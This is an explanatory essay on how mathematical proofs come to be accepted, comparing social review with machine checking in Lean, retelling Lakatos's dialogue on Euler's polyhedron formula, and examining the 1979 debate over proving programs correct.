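# Proof acceptance as a social process rather than mechanical checking

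## What it means for a proof to be accepted

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms, definitions and results already proved. Almost nobody checks every step of a proof, though in principle anyone with enough patience could. Mathematicians mostly come to believe a new theorem because other mathematicians have heard the argument, read it, objected to it, repaired it and used it in their own work. This social process leads to acceptance, which means that a community treats the result as established and builds on it.

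A computer program can also check a proof step by step, if someone first writes the proof in a language the program can read. People have debated how far such mechanical checking could replace the social process since at least 1979, when three computer scientists used the contrast to argue against trying to prove programs correct. The debate now has a practical importance it used to lack, because AI systems write proofs longer than any person could read.

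### One theorem, written two ways

An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that aims to convince trained readers and leaves out the routine steps. The usual specimen is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it. Wiedijk, in *The Seventeen Provers of the World*, chose this theorem to compare seventeen pieces of proof-checking software, partly because it is one of the two that people always show to non-mathematicians. It goes like this:

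Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor greater than 1. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even as well. This contradicts the assumption that a and b have no common factor greater than 1, so no such fraction exists.

Someone who remembers school algebra can check this in a minute or two, but does a good deal of work without noticing. With a formal proof, the reader doesn't have to do that work. Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps. The mathematician Hales, in *Formal Proof*, adds that it supplies every inference back to the axioms, even where turning the intuition into logic would be routine. People write such proofs in software called a proof assistant, which then checks them. Lean, which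 the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is now the most widely used. Isabelle, Mizar and Coq (since renamed Rocq) are older.

A proof assistant would first require the author to decide what the theorem says. Lean treats natural numbers, integers, rationals and reals as separate types of data, so the author has to say which type a and b belong to and how they relate to √2, which is a real number. The author can avoid the real numbers by proving only that m² never equals 2n² when m and n are natural numbers with no common factor. Some of the systems in Wiedijk's collection had no real numbers, and their users proved a statement of roughly this kind. This is the main part of the theorem, but the author still has to show, for instance, that if √2 were a quotient of integers it would also be a quotient of natural numbers. *Number Theory*, a chapter of the tutorial *Mathematics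 in Lean*, describes this as mathematically obvious and warns that the formal proof takes some effort.

Formal versions also fill in steps that the prose proof skips. The prose goes from √2 = a/b to a² = 2b² without stating that b is not zero. A Mizar version that Wiedijk presents records that b ≠ 0, gets b² ≠ 0 from a named lemma in Mizar's library, and cites further lemmas for squaring the fraction and clearing the denominator before it reaches a² = 2b². The move from "a² is even" to "a is even" needs a lemma too, which the Lean tutorial derives from the fact that a prime number dividing a product must divide one of the factors. The contradiction also has to be spelled out: 2 divides a and b, so 2 divides their greatest common divisor, which is 1, and 2 does not divide 1.

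The formal proof can still be short. *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026), a personal blog post, gives the main argument in about ten lines because a library supplies the rest. Without libraries and abbreviations, formal mathematics becomes impractically long. Hales cites a calculation that writing the number 1 would take over 4 trillion symbols in the primitive terms of Bourbaki, the French group that tried to set out mathematics from its foundations.

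How formal and informal proofs relate is disputed. According to what philosophers call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct insofar as it indicates that somebody could produce a formal one. *Accepted proofs* (2023), by the number theorist Andrew Granville, objects that mathematicians whose proofs are accepted rarely think about formalization, and that different Lean users might formalize Pythagoras's theorem quite differently. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) raises the related difficulty that the formal proof would have to express the same claims as the informal one and follow the same steps. For example, the irrationality of √2 can also be proved by counting how often the prime 2 occurs in each side of a² = 2b², which is an even number of times on the left and an odd number on the right. A formal version of that argument establishes the same theorem as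 the proof above, but it would be odd to call it that proof's formal counterpart.

### What the machine checks

Lean users get much of their help from tactics, small programs that fill in proof steps or search for them, and increasingly from AI. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, that a proof can come from an untrusted source because a small trusted program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. According to *What is the kernel?*, keeping the kernel small and separate makes the whole system more trustworthy. A user can also ask Lean to list the axioms a proof depends on. Three are standard, and any others may mean a gap or an extra assumption.

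Kernels are programs and can have bugs, so people have written more than one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker that can recheck all of Lean's main library and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends a stricter test for proofs from sources that might try to mislead, in which it includes AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. Several independently written kernels must all accept the proof, so a bug would have to affect all of them to let a false proof through.

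The library, Mathlib, held more than 120,000 definitions and about 260,000 theorems by March 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026). Authors can build on these instead of starting from the axioms each time. The people who maintain Mathlib, a few of them full time, decide which definitions to include and how to write them. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that this process had been largely democratic, but that it ends in one decision even where several would have been defensible. Mechanical checking therefore depends on a social process. The kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from Mathlib's definition of a prime number, but people have to judge whether that definition captures what mathematicians mean by "prime".

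A formal proof establishes an exact statement, called the specification, which may differ from what its author had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a Lean definition of Fermat's Last Theorem which amounts to saying that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The real theorem, as given on the Lean project's page about it, is about positive integers.

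The author would soon discover this slip, since the kernel will reject any proof of a false statement. An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally added a condition that no numbers satisfy, the statement would be true only because it covers no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, warns that a green checkmark can certify the wrong theorem in this way.

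A competent reader can check the formal statement of Fermat's theorem by reading two lines. But Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relied on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib did not yet contain the necessary definitions. Somebody would have to read those lines to confirm that a Lean proof of the statement proved the actual conjecture.

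### The ordinary route to acceptance

Most theorems have never been checked by a proof assistant's kernel. *Proof in the time of machines* (Granville, 2023) quotes David Hume's 1739 description of the alternative, in which a mathematician grows more confident each time he runs over his proof, more confident still when his friends approve, and fully confident only when the learned world assents.

Today, acceptance usually starts with a conversation or a seminar talk. An hour is too short to check the details, so the audience tests the strategy. They ask whether the argument gets past the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts, and whether the same reasoning would also prove something known to be false. If the strategy holds up, the author writes up the proof and posts it as a preprint, a paper that anyone can read before a journal has judged it.

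Specialists then read the proof, though seldom from the first line to the last. According to Granville, the community accepts a sophisticated proof if experts can appreciate the overall strategy and an expert on each technique can verify the part that uses it. There may be no single person who has checked all of a long paper. Readers also translate the argument into their own terms as they go, since they mostly want ideas for their own research.

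A journal editor then asks an expert, the referee, for a report. Referees judge more than correctness. J. E. Littlewood, a leading British analyst of the last century, used to ask them whether a result was new, correct and surprising. Because referees have little time, they concentrate on the unfamiliar steps, where mistakes are most likely, and trust standard techniques. Granville thinks this is mostly reasonable, because experience suggests that slips in well-used techniques are easy to repair. Aravind Asok of the University of Southern California similarly told Quanta Magazine that mathematics has been "remarkably robust" even though the literature contains many errors. Refereeing does sometimes fail. Granville mentions mistakes in world-leading research that the community accepted for a while, including some in work by Vladimir Voevodsky, who had won the Fields Medal.

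Publication therefore guarantees less than an outsider might think. Hales gives the example of Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper", a proof in geometry whose preprint runs to 1,728 pages. Almgren spent over a decade writing it, and it came out in 2000. Hales says he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and he asks whether the reputations of the author and editors are enough to let him cite it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". No researcher can verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust.

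After a theorem is published, other people apply it to cases its author never considered. If it is wrong, one of these applications may contradict something already known. This is probably a harder test than refereeing, but it only covers results that somebody wants to use. Successful theorems end up in textbooks, by which time several people may have shortened the proof, and students work through it every year. People have been going over the √2 argument in this way for more than two thousand years. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) argues that the discussion that convinces mathematicians has changed little between Plato's Academy and a university department, even though the institutions around it have come and gone.

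### What people want from a proof

A proof can assure people that a statement is true, help them understand why it is true, and provide a result, lemmas and methods that others can build on. These benefits are separate, but this is easy to forget because a good informal proof tends to provide all of them at once.

Trustworthy Systems' *What does a formal proof look like?* shows on a very small scale that a proof can provide assurance without understanding. It proves the theorem on square roots twice in Isabelle, once in a version that follows the familiar argument and that an expert can read, and once as eighteen terse commands. Isabelle accepts both, so they offer the same assurance, but the commands explain almost nothing. The document does not treat this as a problem, since sometimes one only wants to know what is proved.

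Many mathematicians are less comfortable relying on mechanical checking. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematical knowledge exists in the minds and social fabric of the people who think about a subject. Granville compares a proof assistant's verdict to "because I told you so," the final answer a child gets after asking "why?" too many times.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that a team of AI agents had written a complete Lean proof of the theorem. A comparison tool confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, which rules out the problem with the zeros. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles proved it with help from Richard Taylor. The Lean proof made them more certain of the theorem but did not improve their understanding of it. Buzzard, who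 leads a human project with the same goal, compiled the 13 million lines himself and, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, said that the result tells us nothing about mathematics.

Formalization can provide insight as well as assurance. When Peter Scholze could not tell whether his own proof of a difficult theorem was correct, a team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz formalized it in Lean, confirmed it, and found a cleaner proof in the process. Insight can also come without much assurance. The Italian school of algebraic geometry had a distinctive geometric style but made many errors, and it faded as more rigorous methods spread.

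A mathematician can cite Almgren's theorem and build on it without understanding its proof, as long as the statement is clear and there is good reason to believe it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University likes Lean because it lets mathematicians work this way. He compares this to buying a spaceship part off the shelf, so that each engineer doesn't need to understand everything from the iron ore up.

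This matters for AI because a supervisor who cannot redo a piece of work has to rely on a community of experts, a machine, or both. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes using both: Lean checks the proof, and a human checks that the formal statement matches what people meant. He doubts that expert review alone can keep up with arguments that exceed human ability, and he offers this as a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods of judging AI work that the judges could not have produced or fully checked themselves. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, at 17 million lines of Lean, is the sort of case he has in mind. The proposal depends on someone being able to write a specification and someone else being able to read it. Where no one can write one, the supervisor still has to rely on the experts. Miranda is hopeful and suspects that most of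 what people care about, including love, could be expressed mathematically. That seems optimistic when the statement of the Hodge conjecture alone takes 10,000 lines.

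## How criticism changed the proof of Euler's polyhedron formula

The best-known study of how mathematicians criticise and repair a proof is a classroom dialogue by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), a teacher presents a proof about solid shapes and the pupils attack it, often in the words of nineteenth-century mathematicians, whom the footnotes identify. Lakatos published the dialogue in four parts in a philosophy journal, and it came out as a book, *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), two years after his death. He argued against philosophers who identified mathematics with formal systems. In his view, mathematics grows because people make guesses, criticise them and improve them. His work influenced both the 1979 attack on program verification and the social constructivists, who treat mathematical knowledge as something communities produce.

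### The formula and its proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2 for the polyhedra he tried, where V is the number of vertices (corners), E is the number of edges and F is the number of faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher's proof adapts one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811. It has three steps:

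1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and has a thin rubber surface. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This removes one face and no edges or vertices, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
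3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total stays the same in both cases. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the whole network had 1 too, and the polyhedron had 2.

The pupils first object to the third step, because removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edge or vertex. The teacher replies that triangles should be removed only from the boundary. A pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth triangle takes away two edges and no vertex, leaving two triangles that no longer touch. The teacher retreats to claiming that some suitable order exists. This is true, but Lakatos traces the first proof of it to 1941, 130 years after Cauchy. *Uma prova elementar da fórmula de Euler usando o método de Cauchy* (2020) instead repairs the step by allowing one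 more kind of removal.

Lakatos calls these local counterexamples because they refute a step of the proof while the formula remains true of the cube. A global counterexample refutes the formula itself.

### Four responses to a counterexample

Simon Lhuilier published several global counterexamples in 1812–13. One was a cube with a cubical hollow inside, an idea he got from a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals had other crystals visible inside them. The hollow cube has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another was a picture frame with mitred corners, so that the front and the back each consist of four faces. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) gives the count for the frame as 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

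One could give up the formula, which Lakatos calls surrender. He was more interested in how people try to keep it.

A pupil called Delta refuses to accept that the hollow cube is a polyhedron. He calls it a monster and redefines a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons rather than a solid with polygonal faces, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. Ernest de Jonquières argued like this in 1890. To exclude the picture frame, he also required that through any point there should be some plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon, which is impossible for a point in the frame's opening. In this method, called monster-barring, the theorem and its proof stay the same while the definition of a polyhedron gets longer with each new counterexample. Another pupil asks sarcastically why Delta doesn't define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, a definition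 Richard Baltzer had seriously suggested in 1860.

Exception-barring is more candid, because its users admit that the hollow cube and the frame are polyhedra and restrict the theorem to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Lhuilier seems to have thought his list of exceptions was complete, but in 1832 Hessel noticed that two tetrahedra joined along an edge give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. A more cautious mathematician could restrict the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That version is true but too narrow, since a cube with a small dent also satisfies the formula. Both restrictions leave the definition of a polyhedron unchanged, and neither requires anyone to find out which step of the proof failed.

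Monster-adjustment changes the counting but leaves the theorem, the proof and the official definition alone. If each five-pointed star on Kepler's "urchin", a spiky solid, counts as a face, the solid has 12 faces and the formula gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If the surface is seen as 60 triangles instead, the formula gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Louis Poinsot counted stars in 1809 and reported that the formula failed. In 1858 he said it held for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones, apparently because he now saw triangles. *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) describes both monster-adjusters and monster-barrers as revising definitions, the former until the monster is no longer a monster and the latter until it is no longer a polyhedron.

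Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation, which means going back to the proof, finding the lemma that a counterexample violates, and making it a condition of the theorem. A lemma is a smaller statement that a proof relies on, and each step of Cauchy's proof relies on one. The picture frame fails at the first step because it cannot be stretched flat after a face is removed. The teacher therefore restricts the theorem to "simple" polyhedra, meaning those that can be stretched flat in this way.

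A pupil then places a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face. This solid is simple, but V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The uncovered part of the top face is now a square ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two, so the second step adds an edge without adding a face. The teacher adds a second condition, that every diagonal must divide its face in two, and calls such faces simply connected. He keeps the proof but restricts the theorem, which is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected.

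### Hidden lemmas and proof-generated concepts

Even this version has a counterexample. A cylinder has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. One can remove the bottom and stretch the rest flat. Its faces have no corners and therefore no diagonals, so it is trivially true that every diagonal divides its face. One pupil protests that everybody had assumed the faces could be cut into triangles, and another replies that nobody had said so until the cylinder came up.

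Lakatos calls an unstated assumption in a proof a hidden lemma. People may leave it out because it seems too obvious to mention or because they have never imagined that it could fail, and it is hard to tell afterwards which. He advises stating the lemma and making it a condition of the theorem.

Mathematicians introduce terms such as "simple" and "simply connected", known as proof-generated concepts, because a proof needs them. These concepts can apply to more than the ideas they replace. A globe with a political map on it is not a polyhedron in the ordinary sense, but Cauchy's proof works for it as long as no country or sea is ring-shaped. The pupils later find a formula in which each tunnel lowers the total by 2 and each ring-shaped face raises it by 1. This explains why a frame whose front and back are single rings satisfies Euler's formula despite its tunnel, with 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. By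 this stage the theorem is about surfaces rather than solids and belongs to topology.

*Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) points out that Lakatos never says exactly what makes a definition proof-generated. Every mathematical definition is eventually used in some proof, so appearing in one can't be enough. The polyhedron case suggests a stricter test, which is whether someone introduced the definition because a particular step in the proof would otherwise fail.

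The book's second example passes that test. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that the sum of any convergent series of continuous functions is also continuous, meaning roughly that it has no jumps. But the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …, which Joseph Fourier had already studied, converges to a sawtooth with jumps. In 1826 Niels Abel pointed out that the theorem had exceptions and restricted it to a safe class of series. In 1847 Philipp Seidel reexamined the proof and found the hidden lemma.

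The logician Solomon Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, writes out the gap in modern notation. Let f be the sum of the series and sₙ the sum of its first n terms. To show that f(y) is close to f(x) when y is close to x, one uses the inequality

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − sₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |sₙ(x) − f(x)|

and tries to make each term on the right small. The middle term is small for y near x because sₙ is continuous. The last is small if n is large enough. The first also needs a large n, but how large may depend on y, and y has to vary. Near a jump in the sawtooth, the series needs more and more terms, so no single n works for every y. The missing condition is that one n should do for all points at once, and mathematicians now call this uniform convergence.

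### Acceptance as an invitation to criticise

When the pupils ask the teacher whether he is sure of his three steps, he says that of course he isn't. He values the proof because it breaks one conjecture into several smaller ones, which gives critics more claims to challenge. On this view, accepting a proof means working with it until somebody finds a counterexample, and then using the counterexample to improve the theorem.

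Lakatos did not think that long acceptance showed that a proof had survived criticism. When no counterexamples turn up, people stop being suspicious and treat doubtful lemmas as trivial. Some mathematicians did this with Euler's formula even after counterexamples had been published. August Crelle's textbook of 1826–27 gave a proof of the formula for all polyhedra, more than a decade after Lhuilier's paper. Jacob Steiner read Lhuilier's list of exceptions and still concluded that the formula held for all polyhedra. Hessel rediscovered the hollow cube in 1832 without knowing that Lhuilier had described it. Acceptance has a serious weakness as evidence, because a community can go on believing a false statement for decades if the people who find the exceptions and the people who write the textbooks don't read each other, or do so without changing their views.

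### Feferman's objections

Feferman agreed with much of this, but complained that Lakatos "plays only one tune on a single instrument". Lakatos dated the discovery of his method to the 1840s, so it is unclear how the method could explain earlier mathematics. Mathematicians accepted imaginary numbers without a counterexample forcing them to. They developed group theory and linear algebra because these organised large amounts of existing material. The conjectures Lakatos studied all have the form "every A is a B", but many theorems don't, such as the one that a regular 17-sided polygon can be drawn with ruler and compass.

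Lakatos had conceded part of this. The teacher in his dialogue remarks that proving and improving go together mainly in young, growing theories, and that in mature ones the proof may leave the conjecture as it was. This restriction makes the method more plausible but a worse general account of how mathematics grows. The teacher's remark also fits Granville's view that most slips in well-used techniques are easy to repair. In a mature field, mathematicians may hardly ever withdraw their acceptance of a proof, even if that acceptance is provisional in principle.

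Feferman also thought ordinary logic could describe the same episodes. Suppose the conjecture is that everything with property A has property B. The proof derives some lemmas from A and then derives B from the lemmas. If the second part doesn't follow, a lemma is missing, and one can add it to the hypothesis. "Every polyhedron" becomes "every polyhedron that is simple and has simply connected faces". Feferman argued that Lakatos needed a standard like this, because he never explained what makes one proof better than another.

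A defender can answer that this describes the repaired theorem without explaining how anyone found the repair. The dialogue gives the example of requiring polyhedra to have at least 17 edges. This condition would exclude the cylinder and leave the logic in order, but it has nothing to do with why the proof failed, and it would also exclude the cube. Choosing a better condition requires understanding the argument. Feferman seems right that logic supplies the standard for a finished proof, and Lakatos seems right that people need more than logic to produce one.

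Lakatos and Feferman also disagreed about whether criticism ever stops. Feferman's counterexample was the positive integers, a concept he considered perfectly clear and that critics of proofs in number theory had never needed to revise. Kappa, the dialogue's sceptic, attacks arithmetic by arguing that two articles weighing two pounds each, in a box weighing one pound, make five pounds. This is a weak reply, since the box is a third weight. Feferman noted that one can never be sure which pupils speak for Lakatos, and a charitable reading is that Kappa doesn't here.

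### Historians' corrections

Lakatos wrote that Euler stated the formula for all polyhedra, but *Looking backward* (2017) takes Euler's phrase "solid enclosed by plane surfaces" to mean a convex polyhedron. If that is right, Lhuilier's examples never contradicted Euler's theorem. Lakatos's dialogue partly answers this objection through a pupil called Pi, who argues that the early geometers had never thought of picture frames as polyhedra, so the critics stretched the concept. He still counts this as progress, because the stretched concept led to a better theorem.

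The Cauchy example is more disputed. According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021), Cauchy said nothing about his 1821 theorem for decades, then restated it in 1853 and explained why an example like Abel's did not contradict the new version. Many historians think he had added uniform convergence. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) objects that the modern condition involves two variables, x and n, while Cauchy used only x and let it range over a number line that included infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), Abraham Robinson, who produced the first coherent theory of infinitesimals, judged the 1821 theorem incorrect without further assumptions and the 1853 version correct. Lakatos later argued that the original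 theorem was correct if x could take infinitesimal values. Feferman thought this showed the dangers of Lakatos's free-wheeling approach to history.

Defenders reply that Lakatos was offering a pattern, not a history. In *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog discussion, one reader asks whether the method is meant to describe or to prescribe, and the answer quotes Lakatos's admission that real history "may deviate slightly" from it. Lakatos went further in a footnote to the dialogue, joking that actual history is often a caricature of its rational reconstructions. This defence is reasonable if the method is advice about what to do with a counterexample, but poor if the method is supposed to explain how mathematicians came to accept their theorems, because then the history is the evidence. Seidel's repair is sound in either case. Whatever Cauchy had meant in 1821, his theorem was false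 on a reading that was standard by 1847, and Seidel found the condition that made it true.

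## The 1979 argument against proving programs correct

In May 1979, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people believe theorems because of a social process, that no such process could work for proofs about programs, and that attempts to prove programs correct were therefore "bound to fail". They cited Lakatos and used a view of mathematics similar to his to criticize some of their colleagues.

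*Communications of the ACM*, which published the paper, printed eleven letters about it that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Most praised it. The main dissenters were Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer, both of whom worked on proofs about programs. Opinion remains divided. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, reports that Harry Lewis of Harvard planned to include the paper in a collection of classics, and that a colleague of Lewis wanted it left out because it was a polemical overreach.

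### What a proof about a program looks like

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In the method Robert Floyd set out in 1967, the verifier writes an entry assertion, which states what must be true when the program starts, and an exit assertion, which states what should be true when it stops. The verifier then proves that if the entry assertion is true at the start, the program will stop and the exit assertion will be true when it does.

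Maurer's letter gives the example of a program that sorts 100 numbers by comparing neighbours. It keeps track of a position I, which starts at 1. If the numbers at positions I and I + 1 are in order, the program moves one place to the right. If they are out of order, it swaps them and moves one place to the left, or to the right if it is already at the left end. It stops when I reaches 100. Because the position moves back and forth, it isn't obvious that the program ever stops.

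Let U be the number of pairs, adjacent or not, that are out of order. Maurer's proof follows the quantity 2U − I + 99 through the three things that can happen:

- If there is no swap, U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- If there is a swap and a move to the left, U and I both fall by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- If there is a swap at the left end and a move to the right, U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

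While the program runs, U is at least 0 and I is at most 99, so the quantity is never negative. A whole number that falls at every step and never goes below zero can't fall forever, so the program stops. A full verification would also prove that the numbers are in order when it stops.

### Why people believe theorems

De Millo and colleagues described much the same route to acceptance as Granville does, in which mathematicians discuss a proof, referees review it, and others then use the result. They said that people grow more confident in a theorem each time it is restated, generalised or linked to another field. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty. When Paul Cohen introduced the technique of forcing into set theory in 1964, hardly anybody understood it. Others then recast it in algebraic terms,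 and within fifteen years graduate students were routinely learning it.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" cites an estimate by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which their colleagues ignore. Readers pick the ones that look simple and attractive. An unexamined proof does little to raise confidence in a theorem, and even examination may not settle whether the theorem is true. In the paper's example from topology, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's proof. The Japanese group gave way only after a third group produced a proof that agreed with the American one.

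The authors told this story to show that a proof doesn't settle a question by itself, but the story also shows highly motivated experts failing to find an error that must have been there. Maurer blamed such troubles on mathematicians' refusal to check their proofs by computer.

Lamport's letter contains the best-known reply to the premise about belief. He did not think the correctness of a theorem was "to be decided by a general election". The 1979 paper had not quite claimed that it was. It explains why mathematicians feel confident in a theorem, and it accepts that calling a theorem true means that somebody could in principle deduce it formally. Lamport's view of truth is therefore compatible with the paper's account of confidence.

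Lamport was also asking for something more modest than mechanical checking. He wanted programmers to convince readers that their algorithms worked, in the way mathematicians convince each other. The ACM's rules for publishing algorithms, printed in the same issue as the paper, covered indentation and comments but did not require such an argument. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that everyone had mistaken this plea for a rebuttal of the paper. He thought the paper made "excellent observations" but contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with the most naive verifiers, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

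### Why nobody would read a verification

The argument's central premise is that verifications are long, shallow and dull. De Millo and colleagues said that verifying even a small program could take dozens of pages, and they printed an especially ugly formula from one verification as an illustration. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They argued that nobody would sketch such a proof on a napkin or try to generalise it. It could not gain credibility gradually, as a theorem does, so people would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

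Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, had already attacked an earlier version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which its three authors presented at a conference in January 1977. Their conclusion was milder then, as they saw "every reason to believe" that social mechanisms could make verification more like real mathematics, but Dijkstra was still furious. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he objected that they had described verifications as too long and ugly for anyone to want to read, but had never shown that they go unread. He said that researchers in the field exchanged such proofs all the time, and that a formal argument, done with taste, was the most concise way to convey an understanding of something. He ridiculed the idea that one line of program needs 66 lines of proof, roughly the ratio of 20,000 to 300.

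Maurer told a similar story. He had left a colleague who was stuck on why the sorting program stops, and was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting all the out-of-order pairs. He rushed back to tell him. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had said that anybody who did this would become a social pariah. They replied that Maurer could mull over eleven lines of code because the lines were compact and interesting, and asked if he would do the same for a report writer in accounting software. This seems a fair answer, because they had already accepted that people read and discuss proofs about algorithms, and Dijkstra's proofs may well have been mostly of that kind.

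Maurer's other reply is more damaging because it starts from the premise that nobody will read the long proofs. People once translated programs into machine instructions by hand, but programmers now use compilers and trust the output without reading it. Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, returned to the comparison and proposed that computers should certify theorems and people should explain them.

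De Millo and colleagues called trust in a verifier blind faith, but they also recommended building general-purpose software that many people would examine and reuse, so that confidence in it would grow. A proof checker fits this description well. Every theorem in Mathlib, for example, goes through the same small kernel, so people can come to trust the kernel through this social process even if they never read most of the proofs.

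### The length of formal proofs

The authors also doubted that anyone could build an automatic verifier, partly because formal proofs would be too long. They quoted an estimate that formally proving one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even if the proof could assume set theory and elementary analysis. They also cited Albert Meyer's result that, for one very simple mathematical theory, a computer able to decide the truth of every formula up to a thousand bits long would fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons.

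Dijkstra was unimpressed by Meyer's result. He wrote that most theories contain simple statements that nobody can prove at all, and that mathematicians get on with finding theorems that have concise proofs. Maurer compared the argument to an older one about programs that halt. No method can prove halting for every program that halts, but people can still prove it for many. Both were right that we can infer little about the formulas people want to prove from the worst case over all formulas.

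The estimate of 2,000 pages is a more practical worry. Asperti and colleagues replied that a proof of A can assume a lemma B that is proved separately, which logicians call a cut. Eliminating the cuts means copying the proof of B into the proof of A, and doing the same for every lemma behind B, down to the axioms. The alarming estimates of the 1970s assumed something like this, but a checker can verify B once and then only confirm that A follows from it. Maurer, who also allowed lemmas, thought that a formal proof would be ten to a hundred times as long as the informal one. By 2009 the four-colour theorem, the prime number theorem and the Jordan curve theorem had formal proofs of 30,000 to 75,000 lines.

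They were still laborious to write. Asperti and colleagues quoted Hales's estimate of a week's work for each page of a textbook.

### Large programs, changing programs and specifications

Verifiers hoped to start with small algorithms and work up to large systems. De Millo and colleagues replied that programming is discontinuous. They argued that large systems are not just collections of algorithms, since by one estimate more than half of their code deals with user interfaces and error messages, and that changing a single bit can wreck a program in ways nobody can predict. They concluded that there was no reason to expect the verification of a large program to be the sum of many small verifications.

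Maurer considered this one of the most important fallacies in the paper. A careless change can ruin a correct program, but it doesn't follow that the parts of a program must be verified all together. For a program with a main part and n subroutines, the verifier proves that each subroutine satisfies its exit assertion whenever its entry assertion is true, then uses these results as lemmas in a proof about the main part, for a total of n + 1 proofs. Maurer conceded that the techniques were doubtful for some ways of passing data to subroutines, so the objection still had some force against programs that use them.

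The argument from constant change would apply even to a program that divided neatly into parts. An algorithm's specification may stay the same for centuries, but a billing system's can change daily or even hourly. De Millo and colleagues thought a fanatic might spend two or three years verifying a system if it were going to stay the same, but systems in use keep changing. They saw no reason to believe a verification would carry over to a program that differed by one line. Maurer answered that the proofs of unmodified subroutines still hold. He also expected that if a programmer changed a verified program carefully, with an informal reason why the new version works, the proof would change more than the program, but not very much more.

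Neither side had measured this on a real system. Maurer offered to prove a two-page Cobol program for writing cheques correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective. He said that verifying business software had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis asked for evidence that verification found errors any better than ordinary testing, and said that there was none apart from the verifiers' own testimonials. Their demand was reasonable, but they also had little evidence for their own forecast that no large system would ever be verified, except that nobody had done it yet.

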